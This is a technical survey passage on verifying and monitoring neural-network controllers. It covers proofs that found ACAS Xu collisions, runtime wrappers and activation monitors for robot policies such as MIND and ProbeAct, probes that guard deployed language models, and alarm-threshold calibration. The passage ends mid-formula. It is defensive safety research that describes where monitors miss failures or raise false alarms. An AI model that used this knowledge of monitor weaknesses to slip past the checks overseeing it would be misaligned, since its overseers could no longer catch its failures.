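Tools that verify a controller together with the system it controls still handle only fairly small systems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests the tool CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. CLIPPER solved an aeroplane problem with 12 state variables and an attitude control problem with six. Both were among the largest in the set, and CORA, an established tool, left both undecided. The results apply to discrete time steps, so they don't rule out a violation between steps.

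### Collisions that the single-step proofs missed

Katz and colleagues had suggested checking whether following the ACAS Xu networks' advice avoids collisions. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They favoured the system by assuming that its sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed each advisory immediately, and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

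Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network. This left finitely many possible inputs, so they could run the network on each one. They then worked backwards from the collision states. For each group of states, they found every state one second earlier from which the network's advice would lead there. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins. If the search reached that distance, they replayed the encounter without the rounding to see whether the aircraft also collided in the original system.

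The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system advised it to turn back into that path. In another, the advice changed from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, so the network received a very different number for the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

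The 2017 proofs still hold, because they covered only single pieces of advice in particular situations, whereas these collisions result from a sequence of advice and the aircraft's movement in between. Random testing would also have been unlikely to find some of them. In 1.5 million simulations of encounters where the aircraft started at different altitudes, it found an average of 0.07 collisions.

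Bak and Tran then looked for a smaller operating range that they could certify. They proved that the system with rounding was safe when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

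The certification holds only if the deployed system keeps the rounding, because the proof does not cover the original networks. Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. They say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. The method only has to run the network, so it works for networks of any type or size, but a camera image would require far too many grid points.

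### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

None of these methods uses insight into how the network reaches its answers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such insight helps. They trained 151 small transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

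There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so Gross and colleagues could prove the accuracy by trying them all. They also studied the networks' parameters and found that each network combines the four numbers by giving each one about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one. The largest number therefore dominates, and the network copies it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

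They used this explanation to write shorter proofs. They show that if a network of this type handles the relevant simple sequences correctly, it also handles the more complicated ones, so one proof considers only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst possible order for each. Even shorter proofs replace more of the calculation with approximations and subtract the largest error these could cause. The table gives the average accuracy that each proof guarantees.

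| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Simple sequences only | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Further approximations | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Same, with separate worst cases for linked terms | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Restricting the proof to simple sequences cut the work by a factor of about four million and lost less than five percentage points. The next reduction was only sixteenfold but lost another 25 points.

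The drop in the last row has the same cause as the loose bound in the two-unit example. When two terms depend on a shared quantity, taking each one's worst case separately lets that quantity have two values at once. Gross and colleagues knew from their explanation that one of the terms hardly changed with its other input, so they moved its average into the first term and bounded only the small remainder separately. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy. Explanations that matched a network more closely also tended to give tighter bounds for proofs of the same length.

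The main obstacle is what an explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues approximated each of four matrices by its dominant pattern, leaving small errors that looked like noise. Without an explanation of how these errors combined, they had to assume that the errors reinforced each other as much as possible. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. This gap grows quickly with the number of layers. If each of ten layers can change a result by 10% in either direction, the combined error is typically about 30% when the errors are independent, but 159% in the worst case.

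Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, and suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. The lack of a short explanation would be a serious problem for robot policies, which have many layers and whose interpretable features reconstruct the activations only approximately. The networks in this experiment had one layer and lacked several standard components. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and presents the method as a way to assess explanations, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound. That seems a more realistic use for now than certifying a controller, because a robot with a guarantee of 95% accuracy on random inputs could still spend all its time in the other 5%.

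### Using a partial proof in the wrapper

Let $R$ be a *certified operating region*, a set of states that satisfy the safety rules and for which someone has proved that the network's commands are acceptable. Inside $R$, the wrapper can pass those commands on unchanged. Elsewhere it uses a filter or fallback with its own safe set $S$, which doesn't depend on the network. To make the handover safe, the proof must show that

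$$x \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, N(x)) \in R \cup S.$$

Then, if the network takes the plant out of $R$, the plant enters a state that the filter can handle. If the model is correct and the plant starts in $R$ or in the set of states that the filter can handle, it always remains in one of these two sets.

The benefit is fewer unnecessary interventions. For example, a barrier filter may brake the vehicle while it still has room to accelerate. If a closed-loop proof shows that the network always slows down in time from that state, the wrapper does not need to intervene. The wrapper can also skip slow safety calculations inside $R$, which could matter for a check like the black-box Simplex simulation of fifteen aircraft.

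A bound on single commands is less useful. The proof for the two-unit controller shows that its command never exceeds 1.5, but one line of code capping the command at 1.5 would give the same protection for any network. A proven bound is more useful where a cap could do harm, or where the bound enlarges the safe set, as in the delayed-brakes example.

The wrapper also has to determine whether the plant is in $R$, using sensors it can trust and allowing for their error. For ACAS Xu, the region is a range of speeds, and the proof assumes that the drone keeps a constant speed throughout the encounter. If the drone slows from 1,010 to 990 feet per second halfway through, the proof no longer applies, and the fallback may take over too late to prevent a collision. The wrapper would need to leave a margin or decide before the encounter begins whether to rely on the network.

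It is hard even to define $R$ for a controller that works from camera images, because "every image of a clear taxiway" is not a range of pixel values. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe avoids this problem for an aircraft taxiing controller by connecting it to a second network that generates the camera image. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. A verifier can cover ranges of these inputs, but the proof applies only to images that the generator can produce. If a real camera shows a puddle or a parked vehicle that the generator cannot produce, the aircraft is outside the certified region, and the wrapper could not detect this from position and heading alone.

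## Building a monitor on the network's internal activations

Verifiers cannot yet cover the range of images that a robot's camera produces, but a monitor can read the network's activations for each image as it arrives. If certain activations usually accompany failure, the wrapper can slow the robot down or switch to the fallback when they appear.

Early monitors detected only unfamiliar activations. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2019), Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka recorded which units of an image classifier were on and off for each training example. Their monitor raised a warning if the current pattern differed from every pattern recorded for the class the network predicted by more than a chosen number of units. In *Outside the Box* (2020), Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling used the units' numerical values and drew boxes around the values recorded for each class. Such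 monitors can detect that an input is unusual, but they can't identify what is wrong, and many unusual inputs are harmless. More recent work tries to interpret the activations first.

### Recording runs and choosing a layer

The most complete example is MIND, which Ahmed and colleagues built to detect and explain failures of vision-language-action policies. They first recorded successful and failed runs. For the policy OpenVLA, they used three sets of ten simulated tasks, each with twenty starting positions. They built the monitor on nine tasks from each set and twelve of the starting positions, and kept the tenth task and the other eight positions for testing. Neighbouring frames of a run are nearly identical, so testing on frames from the same runs would have overstated the monitor's performance.

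A layer of such a policy computes one activation vector for each *token*, which is a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming movement. The best layer and tokens to read depend on what is being monitored. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to estimate object positions from six layers of a version of OpenVLA. A probe given the image tokens in their two-dimensional layout explained 96.8% of the variation in position at layer 8 and 93.4% at layer 28. A probe given only the last input token did worst at layer 8 (81.5%) and best at layer 20 (88.6%). MIND reads OpenVLA at layer 20 of 32. Ahmed and colleagues tried three layers of another policy, LingBot-VLA, and kept the one in which they could name the most features.

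Zhang and colleagues took the labels for their probes from the simulator, which tracks every object's position. MIND instead uses a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features without labels, and interprets them afterwards.

### Finding features and naming them

For each activation vector $x$, the training of MIND's autoencoder minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i,$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt vector, $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features on. OpenVLA's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are on at a time. On one set of tasks they left 19.5% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and 22.3% at new starting positions. A monitor that reads only the features has no access to whatever information is in that remaining fifth.

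Ahmed and colleagues fixed a list of possible names before examining any feature. Some names describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the next command, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every frame with the names that are true of it. A feature *fires* when its strength exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest value it reached in training. If $F$ is the set of cases in which the feature fires and $X$ the set in which a name is true, the fit between them has two measures:

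$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap X|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap X|}{|X|}.$$

A name qualifies if its precision is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05 and the feature has fired at least 50 times. The feature gets the qualifying name with the highest recall. For example, if a feature fires on 200 frames, and the gripper closes next in 188 of those and in 2,000 frames altogether, the name "gripper closing next" has a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.094, so it qualifies.

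The name must then meet the same requirements on the runs kept for testing, with firings in at least five runs and no more than half of the firings in any one run. In OpenVLA, the number of features that passed at new starting positions ranged from 15 to 31 for coming movements and from 13 to 28 for states, depending on the set of tasks. When the researchers applied the same rule to single neurons, random directions or an untrained copy of the policy, no name passed. In the policy π0.5, the features covered 42 to 53 names per task, compared with 13 to 16 for the raw coordinates of the activations.

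Because the recall requirement is low, a feature named "bowl grasped" could stay off in 95% of the frames in which the robot is holding the bowl, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the network lacks this information. On a physical robot stacking cups, MIND's features covered only six names at the token where Ahmed and colleagues looked for them, while linear probes could recover every quantity on the list from the same layer. MIND nevertheless reports that the policy did not represent a concept if the concept's features never activate, a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

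### Are the features general or memorised?

A named feature is useful in a monitor only if it keeps its meaning in new scenes. Swann and colleagues reported low counts of general features. They averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before fitting their autoencoder, and a person then named features by looking at the runs in which they fired. Ahmed and colleagues dispute the counts. They argue that averaging mixes information about the scene, the instruction and the upcoming movement, and that nobody tested the names on other runs.

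Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) provide independent evidence in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that averaging can destroy information. They replaced a policy's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction while the policy was running. π0.5 completed 81% of its tasks when the autoencoder treated each token separately, but 3% when it averaged the tokens for the coming movements, even though the reconstruction still explained over 95% of the variation. Averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Task completion for a version of OpenVLA fell from 80% to 7%.

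But the effect varied between policies. SmolVLA did about equally well with both autoencoders, and X-VLA improved from 51% to 80% with averaging. The collapse in the OpenVLA version also disappeared when Grant and colleagues put the reconstruction back more gently. So averaging probably explains part of the disagreement about π0.5, but it is less clear how much it explains for OpenVLA.

The two sides' counts for OpenVLA are also closer than the dispute suggests. At most 59 of MIND's 16,384 features, or about one in 280, had names that held at new starting positions. Swann and colleagues had classed fewer than one in 200 as general. The counts measure different things, because a feature can be general without matching any name on MIND's list. Still, MIND shows that an autoencoder can yield dozens of dependable features, but not that most of the thousands of others are general. A direct test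 would apply MIND's naming rule to an autoencoder fitted on averaged vectors, but Ahmed and colleagues don't report that comparison.

A few dozen dependable features may be enough for a monitor, even though explaining everything the policy computes would require knowing what the other features do.

### Testing whether the controller acts through a feature

Activations can contain information that has little effect on the robot's movements. Grant and colleagues found that a linear probe could distinguish types of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every language-guided policy they studied. Yet when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs. A monitor that read the instruction from the activations could therefore correctly detect the "do not" while the robot did the task anyway.

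Researchers change the activations and watch what the robot does. In Ahmed and colleagues' test of OpenVLA, holding a single movement feature at a high value shifted the arm by 5 to 22 centimetres within twenty steps. Random changes of the same size had little effect. The high value was 1.5 times the largest one seen in training, so the test shows that the feature can move the arm, but not how the policy uses it at ordinary strengths.

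In the same test on π0.5, raising the feature named for movement along the positive x-axis unexpectedly cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, whereas raising random features gave a share of 48%. Another feature raised the share to 100%, but it was labelled for movement in the *negative* direction, which it predicted too poorly to justify the label. Probes trained with labels showed the same reversal, so Ahmed and colleagues attribute it to the way π0.5 encodes movement. An alarm can still use a feature like the first, because it predicts the movement correctly. But a wrapper that suppressed such a feature to stop the arm from moving towards a person might speed the arm up.

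Removing a feature is another way to test its role. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) set single features to zero and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They chose features whose activity changed at important moments, such as a grasp, or features with the highest average activity, and compared them with random ones. In π0.5 they tested both the backbone, which processes the images and the instruction, and the *action expert*, which generates the movements. The table shows the average success rates when they removed one feature at a time.

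| Part of the policy | No change | Feature tied to key moments | Most active feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the features tied to key moments mattered more than the most active ones, which suggests that the timing of a feature's activity helps to identify its role. Removing a single feature barely affected the π0.5 backbone, perhaps because several features carry the same information. In the action expert, removing almost any prominent feature stopped the robot from completing its task. Jin and colleagues also found that removing features chosen for their role in one task did about as much damage in other tasks. These failures show that the network needs the features, but they are weak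 evidence that the features are labeled correctly.

Their work also shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations with little error and still lose information the policy needs. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, their autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but the policy's success rate fell from 68% to zero when they ran it on the reconstruction. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 possible values, so a small error can change the choice. In the failed runs, the arm typically stopped moving and never recovered. A monitor doesn't cause this failure, because it leaves the original activations in place, but the reconstruction it reads may lack details the movement depends on.

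Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with single neurons instead of autoencoder features. They matched each neuron's output with words from the language model the policy was built on, and grouped neurons whose words concerned speed or height. In simulation, activating the "fast" group moved OpenVLA's gripper 27.7% further on average than activating the "slow" group. On a real arm, activating the "low" group gave the lowest path, but activating the "high" group made little difference. In the speed test on the real arm, the robot carried out only the unmodified policy's commands, and the researchers compared them with the commands the altered policy would have sent. The "slow" group produced commands for the smallest movements, while the "fast" group's commands resembled those of the unmodified policy. Häon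 and colleagues warn that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks, so a monitor's builder would have to repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

Grant and colleagues raise a more basic problem with naming features. If a policy always saw the bowl in about the same place during training, a feature could represent either the bowl or the place, and the recordings would not show which. To separate the two, they recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert while the robot did one task and copied them into the same layers while it did another in a different scene. In simulation, the robot followed the first task's movements in 99.6% of the 1,968 episodes. The effect was weaker in GR00T N1.5 (57.0%) and SmolVLA (52.1%).

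They then repeated the experiment on a real arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its hand on empty air or on another object there. Without the copied activations, the policy reached for the object in its new place. So the copied activations specified a location in the workspace rather than an object to find. If a monitor's "gripper near bowl" feature tracks such a location, it could fire when the bowl is somewhere else. Testing feature names on the same objects in new positions is therefore more informative than testing them on more runs of the original scene.

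### From features to an alarm

MIND's alarm uses the recent history of each named feature. At every step it records whether the feature is on, the share of recent steps in which it was on over windows of 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on or off. All these numbers form a vector $z_t$, and the score is a weighted sum,

$$s_t = w^\top z_t + w_0.$$

Ahmed and colleagues fit the weights to separate successful runs from the parts of failed runs after something has gone wrong. They leave out the earlier parts of those failed runs, when the policy may still be behaving normally. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. They set the threshold so that about 5% of the successful runs used for fitting cause a false alarm. Without the history, the AUROC on two of the OpenVLA task sets fell from 0.89 to 0.81 and from 0.92 to 0.79.

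A weighted sum has the advantage that an engineer can trace the score back to individual features. With $\bar z$ and $\bar s$ as the averages over successful runs,

$$s_t - \bar s = \sum_j w_j (z_{t,j} - \bar z_j).$$

Suppose the feature "gripper closing next" has a weight of 4 and is normally on in a quarter of frames. If it is on in three quarters of the last 16 frames, it adds 2 to the score. If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and is normally on in half of frames, but is off in all of the last 16, it adds another 1.5. Together they multiply the estimated odds of failure by about 33, and the engineer can see that the gripper is trying to close without grasping the bowl.

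To test whether restricting the alarm to named features makes it less accurate, Ahmed and colleagues compared it with a *dense* monitor that reads the full activations. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, with its false alarm rate in brackets.

| Policy and task | Dense monitor | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
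| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

The named features do about as well as the full activations, so the engineer gets a more readable alarm with little loss of accuracy. The evidence that they do better is weak. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, the difference in AUROC is well within the margin of error, and the halving of false alarms is a drop from five to about three in 88 successful runs. The result of 0.991 also comes from a monitor based on decision trees, not the weighted sum, so its score can't be split exactly into each feature's contribution.

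These alarms mostly detect failures that have already begun. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, the median alarm came 10 steps after the start of the failure, compared with 25 for the dense monitor. On OpenVLA, the medians were between 17 and 28 steps. Flagging runs that take unusually long was much slower, at between 49 and 158 steps. The shorter delays may be enough to stop the robot from repeating a failed grasp, but they would be too long to save a glass it has already dropped. A wrapper that has to prevent the first bad movement still needs to check the command.

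The real-robot results are much weaker. For both tasks, the range of plausible AUROC values includes 0.5, which is chance level. The best of several variants reached 0.84 on the pot task and 0.70 on the cups. On the pot task, it caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successes. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Ahmed and colleagues picked the best variant after seeing the results, although they had planned the variants in advance.

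They think the problem comes from the recordings. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed run showed the failure. In the OpenVLA simulations, the share was about 65%. When they cut the number of OpenVLA runs to match the real robot's, the median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00, which supports their view that a shortage of runs was not the main cause. But operators will usually stop a real robot before it breaks something, so recordings of complete failures may remain scarce outside simulation.

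MIND also uses a language model to write a short account of each failure from the record of named features. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about the grasp and the movement matched that record, but the model named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. On the real robot, the model was right in three of the eight pot-and-lid failures that Ahmed and colleagues could check. The accounts are faithful to the features, but the features do not contain enough information to identify the failure. An engineer can use these accounts as leads when investigating a failure, but a wrapper should not use them to choose between fallbacks.

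### Comparison with other failure monitors

Most other activation monitors output only a score. SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on the activations of successful and failed runs to estimate how likely the current run is to fail. It lost little accuracy on unfamiliar tasks in the comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues. VLA-FAIL (Seligmann and colleagues, 2026) detects failures in fine-tuned vision-language-action policies. Ahmed and colleagues object that most such detectors indicate a failure without identifying what went wrong inside the policy. They compared MIND only with their own dense monitor, so their results do not show whether MIND, SAFE or VLA-FAIL detects failures best.

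A monitor can also do without the activations and watch what the policy does. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes Sentinel, which uses two such monitors side by side. One checks whether the policy keeps changing its mind. Many policies predict a sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then predict again. If a policy predicts 16 movements and carries out 8, the last 8 of one prediction cover the same moments as the first 8 of the next. A policy that generates movements at random from a learned distribution can give different answers even when all is well, so Sentinel compares the two distributions and not just two samples. It adds up the differences $D$ over the run,

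$$\eta_t = \sum_i D(\bar\pi_i, \tilde\pi_{i+1}),$$

where $\bar\pi_i$ is the earlier prediction for the shared moments and $\tilde\pi_{i+1}$ the later one. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a level that few successful runs reach. A robot that plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again would quickly build up a high total.

This check misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong, such as when the robot stalls or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. To catch these, Sentinel's other monitor uses a vision-language model to judge from a video of the run and a description of the task whether the robot is making progress. This monitor is slower, but Agia argues that failures of this kind do not need an immediate response. That is reasonable for a stalled robot, but not for one that is pouring water into the wrong container.

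Agia reports that the two monitors together detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks. This figure can't be compared with MIND's AUROC, because the policies and tasks were different and a detection rate depends on the threshold. Sentinel has the practical advantage of needing only successful runs and a task description, without access to the weights or recordings of failures.

The two approaches would probably miss different failures. When an arm reaches smoothly for the place where an object used to be, its successive predictions agree, so the consistency check would not flag the error. A monitor on the activations might flag it, if the activations contain the object's actual position and the monitor compares that position with where the arm is heading.

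### Using a probe to recover from failed grasps

ProbeAct uses this kind of mismatch. Zhang and colleagues tested it in simulation on a version of OpenVLA, changing the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting position and other conditions. In 300 runs with rearranged objects, they compared the object position that a probe recovered from the activations with the place where the gripper first closed. In successful runs, the probe was off by 3.4 centimetres on average and the gripper by 7.8. In failed runs, the gripper was off by 34.9 centimetres, but the probe by only 10.4 or 12.4 (the paper gives both figures). They conclude that the policy often has usable information about the object's position but fails to use it.

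Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 50,000 examples and left the policy's weights unchanged. A set of fixed rules uses its estimates to detect failed grasps. If the gripper closes completely, there is nothing in it. If the arm rises by more than a set amount while the object's estimated position stays where it was, the robot has also missed. After a first failure, the system pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. After a second failure in the same area, it places a spherical zone around the failed grasp, with centre $c$ and radius $r$, and a control barrier function filter keeps the gripper at position $x$ out of it:

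$$h(x) = \|x - c\|^2 - r^2 \ge 0.$$

The policy can then no longer repeat the same mistake and has to approach from elsewhere.

Across all the changed conditions, ProbeAct raised the success rate from 69.6% to 74.1%, which removes about one failure in seven. It helped most when the robot started in a different position, raising the success rate from 31.9% to 40.3%, and hardly at all when only the background changed. It also helped a version of the policy that had already been trained on such changes, raising its success rate with new starting positions from 28.0% to 32.2%.

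ProbeAct also seems to have made some runs fail, which the average doesn't show. Of 2,591 runs in one part of the benchmark, 1,643 succeeded with and without ProbeAct, 724 failed both times, and 151 succeeded only with it. The remaining 73 presumably succeeded only without it. If so, ProbeAct turned 17% of the failures into successes and about 4% of the successes into failures. At those rates it helps a policy that fails a third of the time but, by Landeg and Tambe's formula, not one that rarely fails.

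Although ProbeAct uses the same mathematics as a safety filter, it does not guarantee safety. Its barrier keeps the gripper out of zones where it failed to pick something up, and those zones may be harmless. The system creates no zone around a person's hand unless the robot has already failed twice to grasp something there. It switches the filter off while the robot is grasping or carrying an object, and deletes the zones when the gripper gets close to its target. The probe that locates the target has no proven limit on its error and is least accurate in the runs that fail. Zhang and colleagues present the system as a way to recover from failures, and it could work well in that role behind a separate filter that protects people and equipment.

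### Probes on deployed language models

Companies already use activation probes to protect language models from misuse, mainly because probes add little computation. The language model already computes the activations, so a linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers adds only about 4,000 multiplications per token, whereas a separate classifier with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 billion.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that uses probes to help block requests for dangerous information. Classifiers that need little computation check all the traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. Anthropic reports that the system used about a fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier that read every exchange in full, and that it refused 0.05% of production traffic. The refusal rate indicates how often the system could be getting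 in the way of ordinary users, but it does not measure how many dangerous requests get through.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A major difficulty was that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. For example, fifty harmful tokens make up half of a 100-token message but only 0.05% of a 100,000-token one, where they barely change an average over all the tokens. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that cope better with long inputs, but found that the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes in how the model is used. They got the best balance of accuracy and computation by combining a probe with a second language model that checks the uncertain cases.

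A robot's wrapper could use the same two-stage arrangement only where there is time for the second check. A chatbot can delay its reply for a second while a slower classifier checks it, but a robot keeps moving. An alarm from the probe would therefore have to slow the robot, or bring it to a state it can maintain, before the second check runs.

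## Setting alarm thresholds and combining monitors

A monitor outputs a score at every step, and the wrapper acts when that score reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but interrupts more successful runs. AUROC does not show which threshold to choose because it summarises performance across all of them. It also ignores how long detection takes. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) discusses a model by Kaczmarek that describes a monitor by its miss rate, its false alarm rate and the distribution of its detection delays. The delays matter because an alarm that comes too late for the fallback to work protects the plant no better than a miss.

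### The latest useful alarm

Let $t_H$ be the time at which harm will occur if nobody intervenes, and $T_F$ the time the fallback needs to prevent it. The alarm has to come by $t_H - T_F$. If the monitor needs a further time $D$ between the first sign of trouble and the alarm, that sign has to appear by

$$t_{\text{sign}} = t_H - T_F - D.$$

Suppose a robot arm will knock over a glass in 2 seconds and takes 0.6 seconds to stop. To prevent this, the monitor has to raise an alarm within 1.4 seconds. If it checks an image every 0.1 seconds, takes 0.1 seconds to process each one, and waits for three high scores in a row, the alarm comes 0.3 seconds after the first suspicious image, so that image has to arrive within 1.1 seconds. Waiting for three scores filters out isolated noise but accounts for 0.2 seconds of the delay.

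Few studies compare alarms with such a deadline. *RESCUE* (2026) does, by restoring saved states of simulated runs to find out when a failing run could still recover. Under one definition of the deadline, every real monitor tested raised the alarm too late in more than half of the episodes where the comparison was possible. One monitor, based on disagreement between several movements sampled from π0.5, raised false alarms in only 2.3% of successful runs, but *RESCUE* estimates that acting on its alarms would still do more harm than good.

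Training labels may be partly responsible. Many detectors learn from failed runs in which every step is labelled "failure", including early steps where the robot was doing nothing wrong. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) marked, frame by frame, where the robot first clearly went off course in 1,500 runs. They trained their detector on automatic warning signs, such as frozen or inconsistent movements, and then on hand-labelled runs it was least certain about. They report that it detected both failed runs and the start of each failure more accurately than earlier methods. However, even an alarm at the start of a visible failure can come too late. A gripper can try again after missing a cup, but an alarm can't help once the gripper has dropped it.

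*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does not mark when a failure starts, because the choice is arbitrary when a policy can retry. It scores each failed run by the fraction of the run that had passed when the alarm came, and counts a miss as 1. Alarms at 0.2 and 0.9 plus one miss would average 0.7. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it gives some credit for the alarm at 0.9, which would be too late if the fallback only worked in the first half of the run. In that case, the wrapper would have missed two of the three failures.

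### When failures are rare

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the policy fails. Ahmed and colleagues tested their monitor on simulated tasks, moving and turning objects until 30% of attempts failed. It caught 99% of failures with a 3% false alarm rate. The table shows what these rates would mean over 10,000 runs of policies that fail less often.

| Runs that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
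|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,970 | 210 | 93% |
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 300 | 3% |

The monitor is equally good in every row, but as the policy improves, failures become rarer while the number of successful runs it could interrupt stays about the same. For half of the alarms to be real at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

An alarm that is right only 3% of the time can still be worth acting on. Acting on it means about 30 needless interventions for each useful one, which is worthwhile if the intervention is a brief slowdown and the failure would injure someone, but not if each alarm stops a production line. People also learn to ignore or disable alarms that are usually wrong, so the harm from a false alarm includes its effect on how they respond to the next one.

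### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold for a given false alarm rate without assuming anything about the shape of the score's distribution. With 99 successful runs and a target of 5%, it sets the threshold at the 95th lowest of the runs' scores, and a new run that scores higher raises an alarm.

1. Run the finished monitor on all 99 runs, none of which its builders used to train it.
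2. Record one number for each run, its highest score.
3. Sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 95th smallest as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new run exceeds it.

For $n$ runs and a target $\alpha$, the rank is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Here that is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$. The extra 1 counts the new run. If the new run is successful and comes from the same conditions, then, ignoring ties, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

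The technical condition is that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The 5% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new runs. Any particular set of 99 runs may contain unusually high or low scores, which leaves the threshold too high or too low for as long as the robot uses it. For nine out of ten sets of this size, the actual false alarm rate lies between about 2% and 9%. More runs narrow this range. Strict targets also require more runs, because the rank exceeds the number of runs unless there are at least 19 for a target of 5%, or 999 for 0.1%.

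The guarantee covers only successful runs. A monitor that produced random numbers would also satisfy it, but would miss about 95% of failures. Designers have to measure the miss rate separately, on failed runs.

### Checking the score throughout a run

The second step above, recording the highest score, is easy to get wrong. A designer might instead calibrate on single moments, so that each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a run contained 20 independent checks, 64% of successful runs would have at least one false alarm. Real checks are correlated because one frame looks much like the next, so the figure would be lower, but this calibration doesn't guarantee that it would be near 5%.

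*ConfGuard* (2026) found the same problem in a monitor for language-model agents that work on predictive maintenance. Calibrating on separate windows of data missed the target, while calibrating on whole machine histories kept every monitor below its limit on both datasets. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses the highest score from each run of a two-armed robot, so only the runs have to be exchangeable, and moments within a run can be related.

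A single threshold for the whole run has a drawback. If scores normally rise from 0.2 during a reach to 0.6 during a grasp, the threshold has to be above 0.6 throughout, and a suspicious 0.5 during the reach raises no alarm. *SAFE* (2025) therefore uses a threshold that varies over time. In a simple version,

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q,$$

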